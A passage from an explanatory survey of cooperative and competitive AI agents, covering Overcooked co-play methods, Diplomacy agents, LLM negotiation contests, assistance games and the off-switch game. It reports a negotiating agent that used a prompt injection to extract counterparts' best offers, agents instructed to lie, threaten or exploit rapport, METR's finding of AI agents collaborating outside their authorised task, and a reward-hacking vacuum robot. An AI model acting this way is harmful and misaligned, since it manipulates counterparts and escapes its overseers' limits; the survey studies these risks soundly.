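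Participants rated the cross-environment agent as the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the most enjoyable to work with, although it didn't score best. They rated a version with some additional practice in the test kitchen significantly above E3T (p < .01). Jha and colleagues found that the cross-environment agent collided with people least often, and they suggest that it had learned to give way as a general norm. Giving way can mean fewer soups, and so can following a person whose plan is poor, which might explain the agent's lower score. The collision counts can't establish that it had learned a norm, since an agent that hesitates a lot would also collide less.

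### Cross-Environment Co-Play

The first attempt to combine varied partners with varied kitchens in training failed. Jha and colleagues added E3T's unpredictable partner to their training across many kitchens, and the average score with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. They suspected that noisy partners and changing kitchens together made the training signal too erratic for a network of that size to learn from in the time available.

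Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination work with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play. First, they train a population of partners separately. Each learns by self-play over the whole range of kitchens, so it maximises the same $J_{\text{CEC}}$ as Jha and colleagues' agent. The population contains six such partners, with versions saved early, midway and late in training. A new agent then practises with partners from this population, who no longer learn, in kitchens fresh from the generator:

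$$J_{\text{CECP}}(\pi_C) = \sum_{m} \sum_{\pi_P} \Pr(m) \, \Pr(\pi_P) \, S(\pi_C, \pi_P; m)$$

Here $\Pr(\pi_P)$ is the probability that the agent is paired with partner $\pi_P$. The score therefore averages over kitchens and partners at once.

The agent has a second task while it learns, which is to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. One part of its network compresses everything it has seen so far in the game into a summary $z_t$. From $z_t$ and the agent's own next action $a^C_t$, another part gives a probability for each possible next state. The penalty is

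$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E} \left[ -\log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a^C_t) \right]$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is what actually happened. If the network gave the true outcome a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gave it 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Training maximises $J_{\text{CECP}} - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, in which λ sets the weight of the prediction task.

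In Overcooked, the two cooks' actions determine the next state. The agent receives its own action as an input, so once it has learned the rules, the partner's move is the only unknown. The penalty therefore trains the agent to include in the summary $z_t$ whatever helps predict the partner. The policy uses the same summary to choose actions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, scores with unfamiliar agents clearly fell.

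The summary seems to hold information about the partner's skill. A simple classifier could use it to identify whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The classifier could not do this with Jha and colleagues' kind of agent. The agent also acted differently depending on the partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot held two onions and the nearer pot, on the right, held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the right pot, as if counting on the partner to add another. With a beginner, it tended to walk up and complete the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

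For the study with people, Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and assigned each at random to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played six games of 200 steps, one with each kind of agent, in random order. The other five agents were:

- fictitious co-play;
- MEP, which rewards a population for varied behaviour;
- CoMeDi, which trains partners to have different conventions;
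- PACE, which rewards an agent for working out whom it is playing with;
- Jha and colleagues' cross-environment agent.

Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than all five other agents across the two kitchens. On a five-point scale after each game, participants rated it higher than the others on "the agent adapted to me when making decisions", and lower on being frustrating and getting in the way. So people gave the highest-scoring agent the best ratings on these points, unlike in the study by Jha and colleagues. Four of the other agents had trained specifically in the test kitchens, which makes the result more impressive.

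The comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored the cross-environment agent a year earlier when paired with people. Nobody yet knows whether E3T would also outscore Cross-Environment Co-Play in a kitchen it has trained in. The two research teams also overlap, and no independent group has repeated the result yet.

It is also unclear what produced the advantage. Compared with Jha and colleagues' agent, the new one had varied partners, a prediction task and more training behind it, since every partner and the agent itself practised for 3 billion steps. The test that removed the prediction task paired the agent with other agents, not people. Zhang and colleagues also measured how differently the members of each population would act in the same situation, with 0 meaning identically, and found their own partners less varied than those of three other methods. Their population averaged 0.299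 over the five standard kitchens, against 0.309 for fictitious co-play, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi. If this measure captures the right kind of variety, the advantage must come largely from training with the partners in many kitchens, from the prediction task, or from both.

### Is self-play itself at fault?

Self-play alone can't explain why some agents work badly with people, because nearly every method here relies on it. Other-Play is self-play with shuffled labels, E3T is self-play with some random moves, and the populations in fictitious co-play and Cross-Environment Co-Play consist of self-play agents. Jha and colleagues' agent practised only with a copy of itself and still did better with people than an agent that had practised with a whole population.

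Training in varied environments doesn't always prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Zhang and colleagues used a foraging game in which two players must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play agents that had trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions when their partner was familiar. Their scores dropped with an unfamiliar partner, and when both the partner and the positions were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play.

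A likely reason is that some conventions work in every layout. Moving the goals breaks the habit "go to the left-hand corner" but not the habit "go to whichever goal is higher up". Two agents that trained separately can learn rules of this second kind that conflict in every layout. Zhang and colleagues found similar splits in Overcooked. In Coordination Ring, some of their partner agents preferred to walk clockwise and others anticlockwise, even though all had trained across the full range of kitchens.

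An experiment by Jha and colleagues supports this explanation. They added two pink squares to the game with green squares, so that players could score by taking opposite squares of either colour, but had to agree on which. In new layouts with new partners, the cross-environment agents' score fell from 0.966 to 0.446. These agents still did far better than agents trained on one layout, which scored almost nothing, but training on varied layouts gave them no way to agree on a colour.

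The objective $S(\pi_C, \pi_C; m)$ rewards an agent only for working with copies of itself. It may still learn to work with others, depending on the game. If the failures come from unfamiliar situations, practising in many kitchens should remove most of them, consistent with what Gessler and colleagues found when they varied the starting situations. Where several equally good conventions remain, the agent needs experience with partners who follow different ones, and enough time to notice which one its current partner follows.

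### Adapting during a game

Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use agents that adapt through memory. The agents' networks carry information from step to step and learn during training what to keep. In the game with the green squares, agents without this memory never scored above zero.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, a method that trains an agent to adapt explicitly to different types of partner. It compresses recordings of many trained agents into a few numbers per agent, from which a network can predict that agent's next moves. A clustering algorithm then sorts these descriptions into types. The network can also generate new partners of each type, and the agent being trained practises with them while being told their type. GAMMA, an earlier method, also generates new partners from an existing population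 but doesn't sort them into types.

During a game with a stranger, nobody tells the agent the type. At every step, it compares what each type would have done with what the partner did, and shifts its belief towards the types that predicted well. The updating rule, called Fixed Share, never rules a type out completely, so the agent can change its mind when a person changes strategy. It comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take a game of $T$ steps, with $N$ types, in which the best description of the partner changes $m - 1$ times. With a well-chosen switching rate, the extra loss compared with someone who knew the right type throughout is at most of the order of

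$$\sqrt{T \left( m \ln N + m \ln \frac{T}{m} \right)}$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step shrinks in long games if the partner rarely changes. However, this loss measures errors in predicting the partner's moves, not the number of soups the team failed to deliver. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best of its $N$ types, which may still describe a person poorly if none of the types fit.

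TALENTS did better overall than earlier methods when paired with other agents, and its developers report the same result with people in an online study. They used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. An explicit list of types lets a developer check what the agent has inferred about its partner, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to train a separate classifier to find out.

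Another open question is which partners and kitchens an agent should practise with most. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapts MAESTRO, a method for competitive games that picks practice rounds by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best it could have achieved. The adapted method instead picks the combinations of partner and kitchen in which the team scored lowest. Choosing by regret shifted practice towards easy kitchens, while choosing by low scores gave the agent harder ones as it improved.

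Twenty local students played with the agents in five unfamiliar kitchens. The agent trained by You and colleagues outperformed three alternatives, including MAESTRO and self-play in randomly chosen kitchens, in every kitchen except the hardest. You and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest-scoring combinations can be too difficult to learn anything from. The agent's training partners were also earlier versions of itself, which limited how different they could be.

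All these methods rely on the agent to adapt to its partner. The partners in fictitious co-play and Cross-Environment Co-Play respond to events within a game but learn nothing from one game to the next, so the agent never practises with someone who is getting used to it. Carroll and colleagues saw people adapt to their agents in this way. An agent that leads might sometimes be the better partner. In Counter Circuit, for instance, it could start passing onions across the counter and give a newcomer time to catch on. But an agent has little reason to try this over several games if its training partners can't learn between them.

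### Limits common to these methods

Apart from Hanabi and the small grid games, this evidence comes from one cooking game. Its kitchens are tiny, and the cooks can't talk to each other. Varied training has produced agents that can handle a new kitchen layout, which is far less than handling a new kind of work. The numbers of participants are also modest, with 20 each for the Hanabi test and You and colleagues' agent, 40 for Kang and colleagues' state-blocking method, and between 73 and 114 in the larger studies.

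People also spent very little time with each agent. In Strouse and colleagues' study, a game of 300 steps lasted one minute, and Zhang and colleagues' participants played a single 200-step game with each agent. Such tests are suitable for measuring how an agent does with a stranger, but they can't show whether its advantage would last once the person and the agent had got used to each other, or whether a partner that seems pleasant for a minute would still seem so after a week.

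Every objective in this section contains one score that the researchers chose and that both partners share. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known and fixed reward, and that it may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task. Their participants had a reason to accept the reward because they earned ten cents per soup. Someone who wanted to learn the recipe, keep the kitchen tidy or let a child do the stirring would have had no way to tell the agent. The agent might adapt to how this person moves and still work only to make more soup.

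## What does competitive training do better, and what harm can cooperative skill do?

Competition gives an agent practice that gets harder as the agent improves, and the results are easy to score. An opponent also has a reason to look for the agent's weaknesses, while a friendly partner doesn't. This training is useful even for an agent meant to work with people, because it may have to bargain with strangers on a person's behalf. Cooperative skill can also do harm, because agents can use it to work together against someone.

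### An opponent that keeps improving

In self-play, an agent's opponent is always about as strong as the agent, so practice gets harder as the agent improves, without anyone designing harder exercises. In a common-interest game, the pressure to improve can disappear early. Two copies that have settled on "left" in the left/right game already get the full 10 points and have nothing more to learn.

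Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, applied this kind of practice to Diplomacy, a board game of conquest on a map of Europe. Players give orders to all their units at once, so a player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible moves. Their agent, DORA, learned without human games. On each turn it listed a few promising moves, computed an approximate equilibrium among them and learned from the result. It found new moves by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeping the changes that did better.

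In a two-player version, France against Austria, some of the best human players faced DORA after playing as many practice games as they wanted. DORA averaged a score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after correcting for luck.

Bakhtin and colleagues then froze DORA and trained other agents solely to beat it. If $W(\pi_2, \pi_1)$ is the average score of an attacker $\pi_2$ against an agent $\pi_1$, with each side played equally often, the agent's exploitability is

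$$\max_{\pi_2} W(\pi_2, \pi_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Exploitability is zero for a minimax policy, since no attacker can average more than half against it. The best attacker won 90.5% of its games against DORA, so DORA's exploitability was at least 0.405. Strong human players had practised against the same agent without finding a comparable weakness. An attacker trained by a more standard method won only 77%, and a developer who had stopped there would have thought DORA much safer than it was. Adversarial testing can therefore prove that an agent has a weakness but not that it has none.

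Contests also stay useful for testing language models, the systems behind chatbots, for longer than fixed exams, which lose their value once every model gets full marks or has seen the answers in training. A contest gets harder as stronger models enter. *PieArena* (2026), for example, ranks models by having them negotiate business-school cases against one another. It draws on 167 sessions by people at a business school and a much larger number by agents. However, a ranking only compares agents with one another, so the top agent may still be a bad representative if the others are worse.

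*The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes two problems that a test with an obliging seller would have missed, which is a reason to test such representatives against tough counterparts. In retail price negotiations, buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's tended to pay around 2% more than buyers whose agent was equally capable. In another case, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

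### Rivalry between teams

In a team contest, agents learn to cooperate and compete at the same time. In Capture the Flag, each team tries to carry off the other's flag while guarding its own. With two players a side, the payoffs are

$$R_1 = R_2 = -R_3 = -R_4$$

Players 1 and 2 have a pure common interest and are in pure conflict with players 3 and 4. This rivalry means that opponents can exploit poor teamwork. If both members of a team run for the enemy flag, nobody guards theirs, and a competent opponent will take it.

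In 2019, DeepMind researchers presented agents that had learned to play a version of this game in the video game Quake III Arena. They trained a population of agents together, drew each agent's teammates and opponents from that population, and changed the map from match to match. In a tournament that mixed agents and people, the agents won more often than the people, and participants rated them as more collaborative than human teammates. This training varied both partners and settings years before Cross-Environment Co-Play did so in Overcooked. But winning is an imperfect measure of teamwork, because an agent with fast reactions can win while ignoring its teammate.

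### Diplomacy, where allies are also rivals

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players and no fixed teams. Players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. In a draw, the survivors share the victory in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds, so players with 17, 10 and 7 centres get about 66%, 23% and 11%. The shares always add up to the same total, which makes the game zero-sum, but any two players can still gain at the expense of a third. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as a mix of teamwork and betrayal.

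Much of the teamwork consists of one unit supporting another's attack, and the support works only if the ally orders exactly that attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to guess what an ally will do from its earlier moves and from convention.

Paquette and colleagues trained the agent DipNet to imitate moves from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot, a later and stronger agent, added planning to a model of human play. Bakhtin and colleagues tested a seven-player DORA, again trained without human data, by placing one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as the others would average a score of one seventh, or 14.3%.

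| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's score of 11.0% isn't far below par, and DORA did better than par among the weaker DipNets. But when DORAs from two separate training runs played each other, each did very badly among copies of the other, although the same method had produced both. General weakness can't explain this, and Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had reached different equilibria. As in Hanabi, each group had learned conventions that outsiders didn't share. The human-like players in these tests were programs, so the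 scores don't show how DORA would have done among people.

The agent whose networks first learned from human games was then trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning as DORA. In the best version, this later training left the part that suggested moves unchanged. The agent did very well among SearchBots, so competitive training was useful once it started from conventions the other players shared.

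Later work in 2022 kept agents close to human play throughout. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a penalty for departing from a model of human moves. Suppose $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$ and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose it. The agent then looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(a)] - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

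$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy is from human play, and λ sets how much that matters. The agent chooses each move with probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. If two ways of attacking are equally good and people choose the first 80% of the time, the agent does too. If the second is better by λ, the agent chooses it about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for people. The agent therefore follows human convention when moves are equally good and departs from it when a better move is worth the risk. According to the same work, earlier experiments had shown that this kind of planning could predict human moves at least as well as plain imitation while playing much better.

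Cicero, which Meta presented later in 2022, used this kind of planning in the version of Diplomacy with messages. A language model trained on messages from human games wrote to other players in line with the moves Cicero planned. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It learned both its conventions for moves and its language for proposing alliances from human data.

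Since then, researchers have increasingly used general-purpose language models, which learned language and many human conventions in their original training. *Cooperate to Compete*, for example, has them play a war game. In other studies, agents bargain over prices and contracts instead of playing a board game.

### 180,000 negotiations

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) reports the largest such test. Participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The participants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the second, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each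 scenario, every agent met every other in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

Vaccaro and colleagues used four measures:

- **Value claimed** was what an agent got for itself. In a price negotiation, this was the improvement on its best alternative, such as buying from a shop. In a contract negotiation, it was the agent's points, up to 3,500, with 500 if there was no deal.
- **Value created** was the two sides' combined points in a contract negotiation.
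- **Subjective value** was the other side's rating of the outcome, the process, the fairness and the relationship.
- **Efficiency** was the number of messages needed to reach a deal.

A second language model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (firmness in pressing one's own case). Its ratings agreed well with a researcher's on a sample.

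Warm agents reached more deals and earned more overall, but earned less per deal. The figures below show the approximate effect of 50 extra points of warmth, calculated from Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates.

| Negotiation | Effect across all negotiations | Effect among completed deals |
|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Used chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points |
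| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

An agent's average earnings depend on its chance $p$ of reaching a deal, its average result from a deal $V_d$, and its result without one $V_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = p V_d + (1-p) V_0$$

Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 70% of rental negotiations and scores 2,650 points per deal, while a cold agent reaches a deal in 55% and scores 2,800. If each gets 500 points when there is no deal, the warm agent averages 2,005 points and the cold one 1,765. The cold agent would have the higher average if no deal were worth more than 2,100 points. Warmth helped agents in the competition partly because they scored so few points without a deal.

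One of the coldest agents, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to lie, threaten and never settle. In one negotiation it was selling a chair that it could otherwise return to a shop for $40, while the buyer could get a similar one for $120. Any price in between would have benefited both. The agent refused to go below $140, and the buyer went to the shop. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it also struggled to claim value for itself.

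MIT Sloan's summary that warm agents "consistently outperformed" ruthless ones needs some qualification. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from individual negotiations. Because designers chose how warm to make their agents, the warmer instructions may also have been better in other ways. Language models gave most of the subjective ratings, although a separate check found a moderately strong correlation between such ratings and people's own (r = 0.576). All the negotiations were one-off, so a bad reputation could not hurt an agent later.

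Aggressive bargaining can also succeed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in bargaining games with several players. The statistical agents made aggressive offers that others often rejected, yet they gained the most. A rejection may do an agent little harm if it can make another offer, but a buyer who has gone to the shop won't come back.

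The competition also exposed a weakness that polite bargaining wouldn't have. An agent called "Inject+Voss" asked its counterparts to list their next offers, including their best and final one, and assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. This is a prompt injection, a message written to make a language model act against its instructions. It worked often enough to put the agent second for value claimed, though its counterparts rated it near the bottom. The overall winner, "NegoMate", privately worked out its priorities and walk-away point before it replied. It came first for points earned and second for subjective value.

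The 157 designers who entered both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant, on average, after feedback on the first round. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may have caused the change. If so, it pushed designers away from warmth, which was helping their agents.

### Cooperation against outsiders

Paying attention to a partner's wishes can help the partner, but it can also make them easier to exploit. "Therapist 2.0", an agent rated high in both warmth and dominance, had instructions to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get the best possible terms. In one negotiation, it sold a chair with a small cushion for $126. The buyer, who could have bought the chair for $120 at the shop, thanked it warmly.

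Dafoe and colleagues named exclusion, collusion and coercion as harms that better cooperation could bring.

Agents that cooperate can harm people outside their group by excluding them. In a harmless example from Diplomacy, a SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored almost nothing, even though nobody had told the DORAs to shut it out. The DORAs' moves fitted together but not with the SearchBot's. If agents that trade with one another developed similar habits, a person or small firm without such an agent could be at the same disadvantage.

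Collusion is cooperation between parties who are supposed to compete. Two shops that agree to keep prices high have solved a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each would otherwise gain by undercutting the other, but their customers pay more. Similarly, in the story that gave the game its name, the two prisoners cooperate by keeping silent, and the police question them separately to prevent it. The four payoffs in the table leave out everyone else, so we can't tell from them whether cooperation between the players is good overall. The problem also arises in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents under test had cooperated with one another outside their authorised task.

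Coercion uses the same skills as cooperation. An agent that can credibly commit to "if you pay, I will deliver" can also commit to "unless you pay, I will publish your letters". Knowing what somebody values helps an agent make a good offer, but also choose an effective threat. The problem is hard to remove because some cooperation depends on coercion, such as fines for people who don't pay their share of a public service.

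### Who pays for a cooperative agent?

An agent's generosity can also let its owner contribute less. Hintze and Adami (2024) studied this with a computer simulation in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. The people in it were simulated players whose strategies evolved over thousands of generations as successful ones spread. Kish (2026) announced the study's later publication in *npj Complexity* for Michigan State University, in *Can AI make society less selfish?*

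In each game, five participants decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor $r$ and everyone gets an equal share, including those who put in nothing. A contribution returns only $r/5$ to the person who makes it, so a selfish participant keeps the unit whenever $r$ is below 5, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed.

Hintze and Adami replaced some of each player's neighbours with AI agents and tried three rules for the agents' contributions. When the agents always had to contribute, the players' willingness to contribute didn't change. When players could set how often the agents around them contributed, they evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own money. With $r = 3$ and four contributing agents, for example, a player who contributes gets $3 \times 5/5 - 1 = 2$, and one who doesn't gets $3 \times 4/5 = 2.4$.

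This result depends on who pays for the agents' contributions. In the simulation, the agents paid for their own, so they cost the players nothing. If the players had paid, they would have had the same reason to limit their agents' contributions as to limit their own.

Under the third rule, the agents copied the player. If a fraction $\rho$ of the player's $k$ neighbours are agents, then a decision to contribute brings in $\rho k$ further contributions. The player's share of that extra money covers the cost when

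$$r \, \frac{1 + \rho k}{k + 1} \ge 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \ge \frac{k+1}{\rho k + 1}$$

With four neighbours, half of them agents, the threshold falls from 5 to about 1.67. The players in the simulation did start to contribute at these lower values, because the agents' help depended on the players' own.

People may not respond in the same way. In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people play a repeated public-goods game online with one bot, which they presented as either a human or an AI. They conclude that cooperation depended on how group members behaved rather than on how the bot was labelled. This fits the simulation's emphasis on behaviour, but participants didn't control agents, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would use agents to avoid contributing.

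### Training and testing with both

Competitive training is good for building strength when the other side is known to have opposing aims, but training with varied partners is better for learning to follow someone else's conventions and adjust to their mistakes. The successful Diplomacy agents combined a model of human play with practice against strong rivals, because they needed to make effective moves and also be understood by their allies.

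Games with ordinary people show how an agent usually performs, while adversarial tests show how badly it can fail when someone tries to exploit it. DORA beat leading players but lost nine games in ten to an attacker built to beat it, so either result alone would have been misleading. The choice of score also matters, because the agent that tricked its counterparts would have finished second if Vaccaro and colleagues had ranked agents only by value claimed.

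An agent that buys things for a person deals with a partner (its user) and an opponent (the seller) in the same transaction. If asked for the highest price it is prepared to pay, it should answer its user fully but refuse to tell the seller. An agent that has practised only with partners may tell both, while practice only against opponents may make it as guarded with its user as with the seller.

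## Why do people and agents with the same goal still come into conflict?

An agent can come into conflict with its user even if it serves no one else (an advertiser, for example) and does only what the user authorised. The two may know different things or interpret the goal differently. Even if they agree on the goal, they may disagree about how to reach it, how much risk to take, when to act or who should do which part of the work. More information can settle many of these conflicts, but getting it usually takes some of the user's time.

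### Partners who know different things

Marschak and Radner (1958), in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*, gave an early account of team theory, the economics of groups with a shared goal. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. According to *Incentives in Teams*, the members need rules for gathering information, by observing and communicating, and for acting on it.

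Suppose a user and her agent both want her to reach a meeting cheaply and on time. A train that runs is worth 10 to them, a flight is worth 6, and a train that doesn't run is worth nothing. The user thinks there is a 10% chance of a strike, so to her the train is worth 9 on average. The agent has just read a union notice giving an 80% chance, which makes the train worth only 2, so it books the flight. She thinks the agent has wasted money, and it would think taking the train was a mistake, although each is right given what they know.

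The agent could end the dispute by telling her about the notice, but she doesn't want to hear about everything it reads. The train is the better choice as long as the chance of a strike is below 40%. A notice that raised the chance from 10% to 30% wouldn't change which choice is better, so the agent needn't pass it on. If the notice raised it to 80% and she would otherwise have taken the train, telling her would raise the average payoff from 2 to 6. The message is then worth sending if having to read it reduces that payoff by less than 4.

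An agent can know exactly what a person wants and still come into conflict with them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that such an agent could choose something the person knows to be disastrous if it lacks a fact the person has.

### Different readings of the goal

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft games, the assistant built the walls of a house too tall. It could see every block already there, but it had the wrong idea of the plan. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the correct height and removed the others.

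Written goals can also mislead an agent. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, though its owner presumably wanted a clean floor.

### Means, risk and timing

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated kitchen that includes conflicts over means and timing. A user asks for an omelette, and the agent agrees to make one. But the user may also want non-dairy milk, or want the drinks served first, and hasn't mentioned either.

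Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give an example of a conflict over risk, in which a self-driving car goes too fast in the snow and its owner tries to take over. Both want to reach the same place. In Milli and colleagues' model, the reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features:

$$R(s, a) = \theta^{\top} \phi(s, a)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features, which for a car might be travel time and the chance of skidding, and $\theta$ gives their weights. The car's weight on skidding is too low. Mathematically, this is another way to get the goal wrong, but it is easier to miss because the car and its owner have the same destination.

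### Who does which part?

Laidlaw and colleagues' first Minecraft assistant built almost nothing, so they tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed, instead of for all the blocks the pair placed. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by keeping the person from building. The two would compete even though they shared the goal of building the same house.

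An agent can also take over too much without any such incentive. Someone who enjoys choosing hotels may be annoyed that the agent has already booked a good one. A score based only on the finished trip doesn't reflect this annoyance, so the designer has to also score how the person and the agent divide the work.

### The assistance game

The assistance game, with its shared reward and hidden objective, covers all of these conflicts except those over facts that have nothing to do with the person's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do. The cooperative version is a game between a person H and an agent R:

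$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

| Element | Meaning | Example from booking travel |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | Fares, free seats and bookings |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | The actions open to the person and the agent | Making a request; searching, asking or booking |
| $T$ | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The chance that a fare sells out |
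| $\Theta$ | The possible objectives θ, of which only the person knows the true one | Wanting a cheap or a flexible ticket |
| $R$ | The reward that both receive, which depends on θ | How well the trip suits the user |
| $P_0$ | The probabilities of the starting states and objectives, which both know | How often such users want the cheap fare |
| γ | The discount on later rewards | A preference for booking soon |

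Economists have long studied how employers can give employees reasons to act in the employer's interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that employees have desires of their own, whereas the agent in an assistance game has none that compete with the person's. The agent makes mistakes only because it lacks information. It also doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. For example, a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should make coffee for the owner, not start wanting coffee itself.

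The agent has a reason to watch the person because their actions are evidence about θ. If $b(\theta)$ is the agent's belief before the person takes action $a^H$, its belief afterwards is

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that a user wants the cheap fare rather than a flexible one, and then she opens the refunds page. If 20% of people who want cheap fares open that page, compared with 60% of those who want flexible ones, the agent's confidence that she wants the cheap fare falls to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.18), or about 44%.

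The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person first makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, but the robot doesn't know this. If the person makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, the robot learns only that paperclips are preferable and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the person's own work by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

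This works only if the robot understands the demonstration as intended. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what an agent should learn from a person's action depends on their whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. Teaching therefore needs a shared convention, and partners without one can misunderstand each other as badly as strangers playing Hanabi.

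### When should the agent ask?

An agent booking travel thinks with probability $p$ that the user wants the cheap fare and not the flexible one. A right guess is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 10. Asking first is worth 8, because the user gets the right ticket but the interruption costs her 2. Booking the cheap fare without asking is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

At $p = 0.7$ this is 4, so the agent should ask. It should book the cheap fare without asking only when $20p - 10 > 8$, or $p > 0.9$, because a mistake is much worse than a question.

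The threshold depends on what is at stake, how easily the user can fix a mistake and how reliable her answer is:

| Situation | Booking unasked at $p = 0.7$ | Asking first | Book unasked when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 4 | 8 | 0.90 |
| A wrong ticket costs 100 | −23 | 8 | 0.98 |
| The user can exchange a wrong ticket, leaving a value of 6 | 8.8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| The user's answer is wrong 5% of the time | 4 | 7 | 0.85 |

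With exchangeable tickets, asking never pays, because the agent can book the likelier fare and let the user correct it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this reasoning into a method for language models called REVOIR. The agent lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act with that answer. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the burden of asking. This differs from asking whichever question reduces uncertainty most. For example, the agent may have no idea whether the user prefers an aisle seat, but the answer is useless if the airline assigns seats at random.

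### When should it defer?

In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let an agent choose between acting at once, proposing the action and waiting, or switching itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action has value $U$, which the person knows and the agent doesn't, and being off is worth 0. If the person allows an action of value $U$ with probability $\pi_H(U)$, the agent's incentive to wait is

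$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi_H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U], 0\}$$

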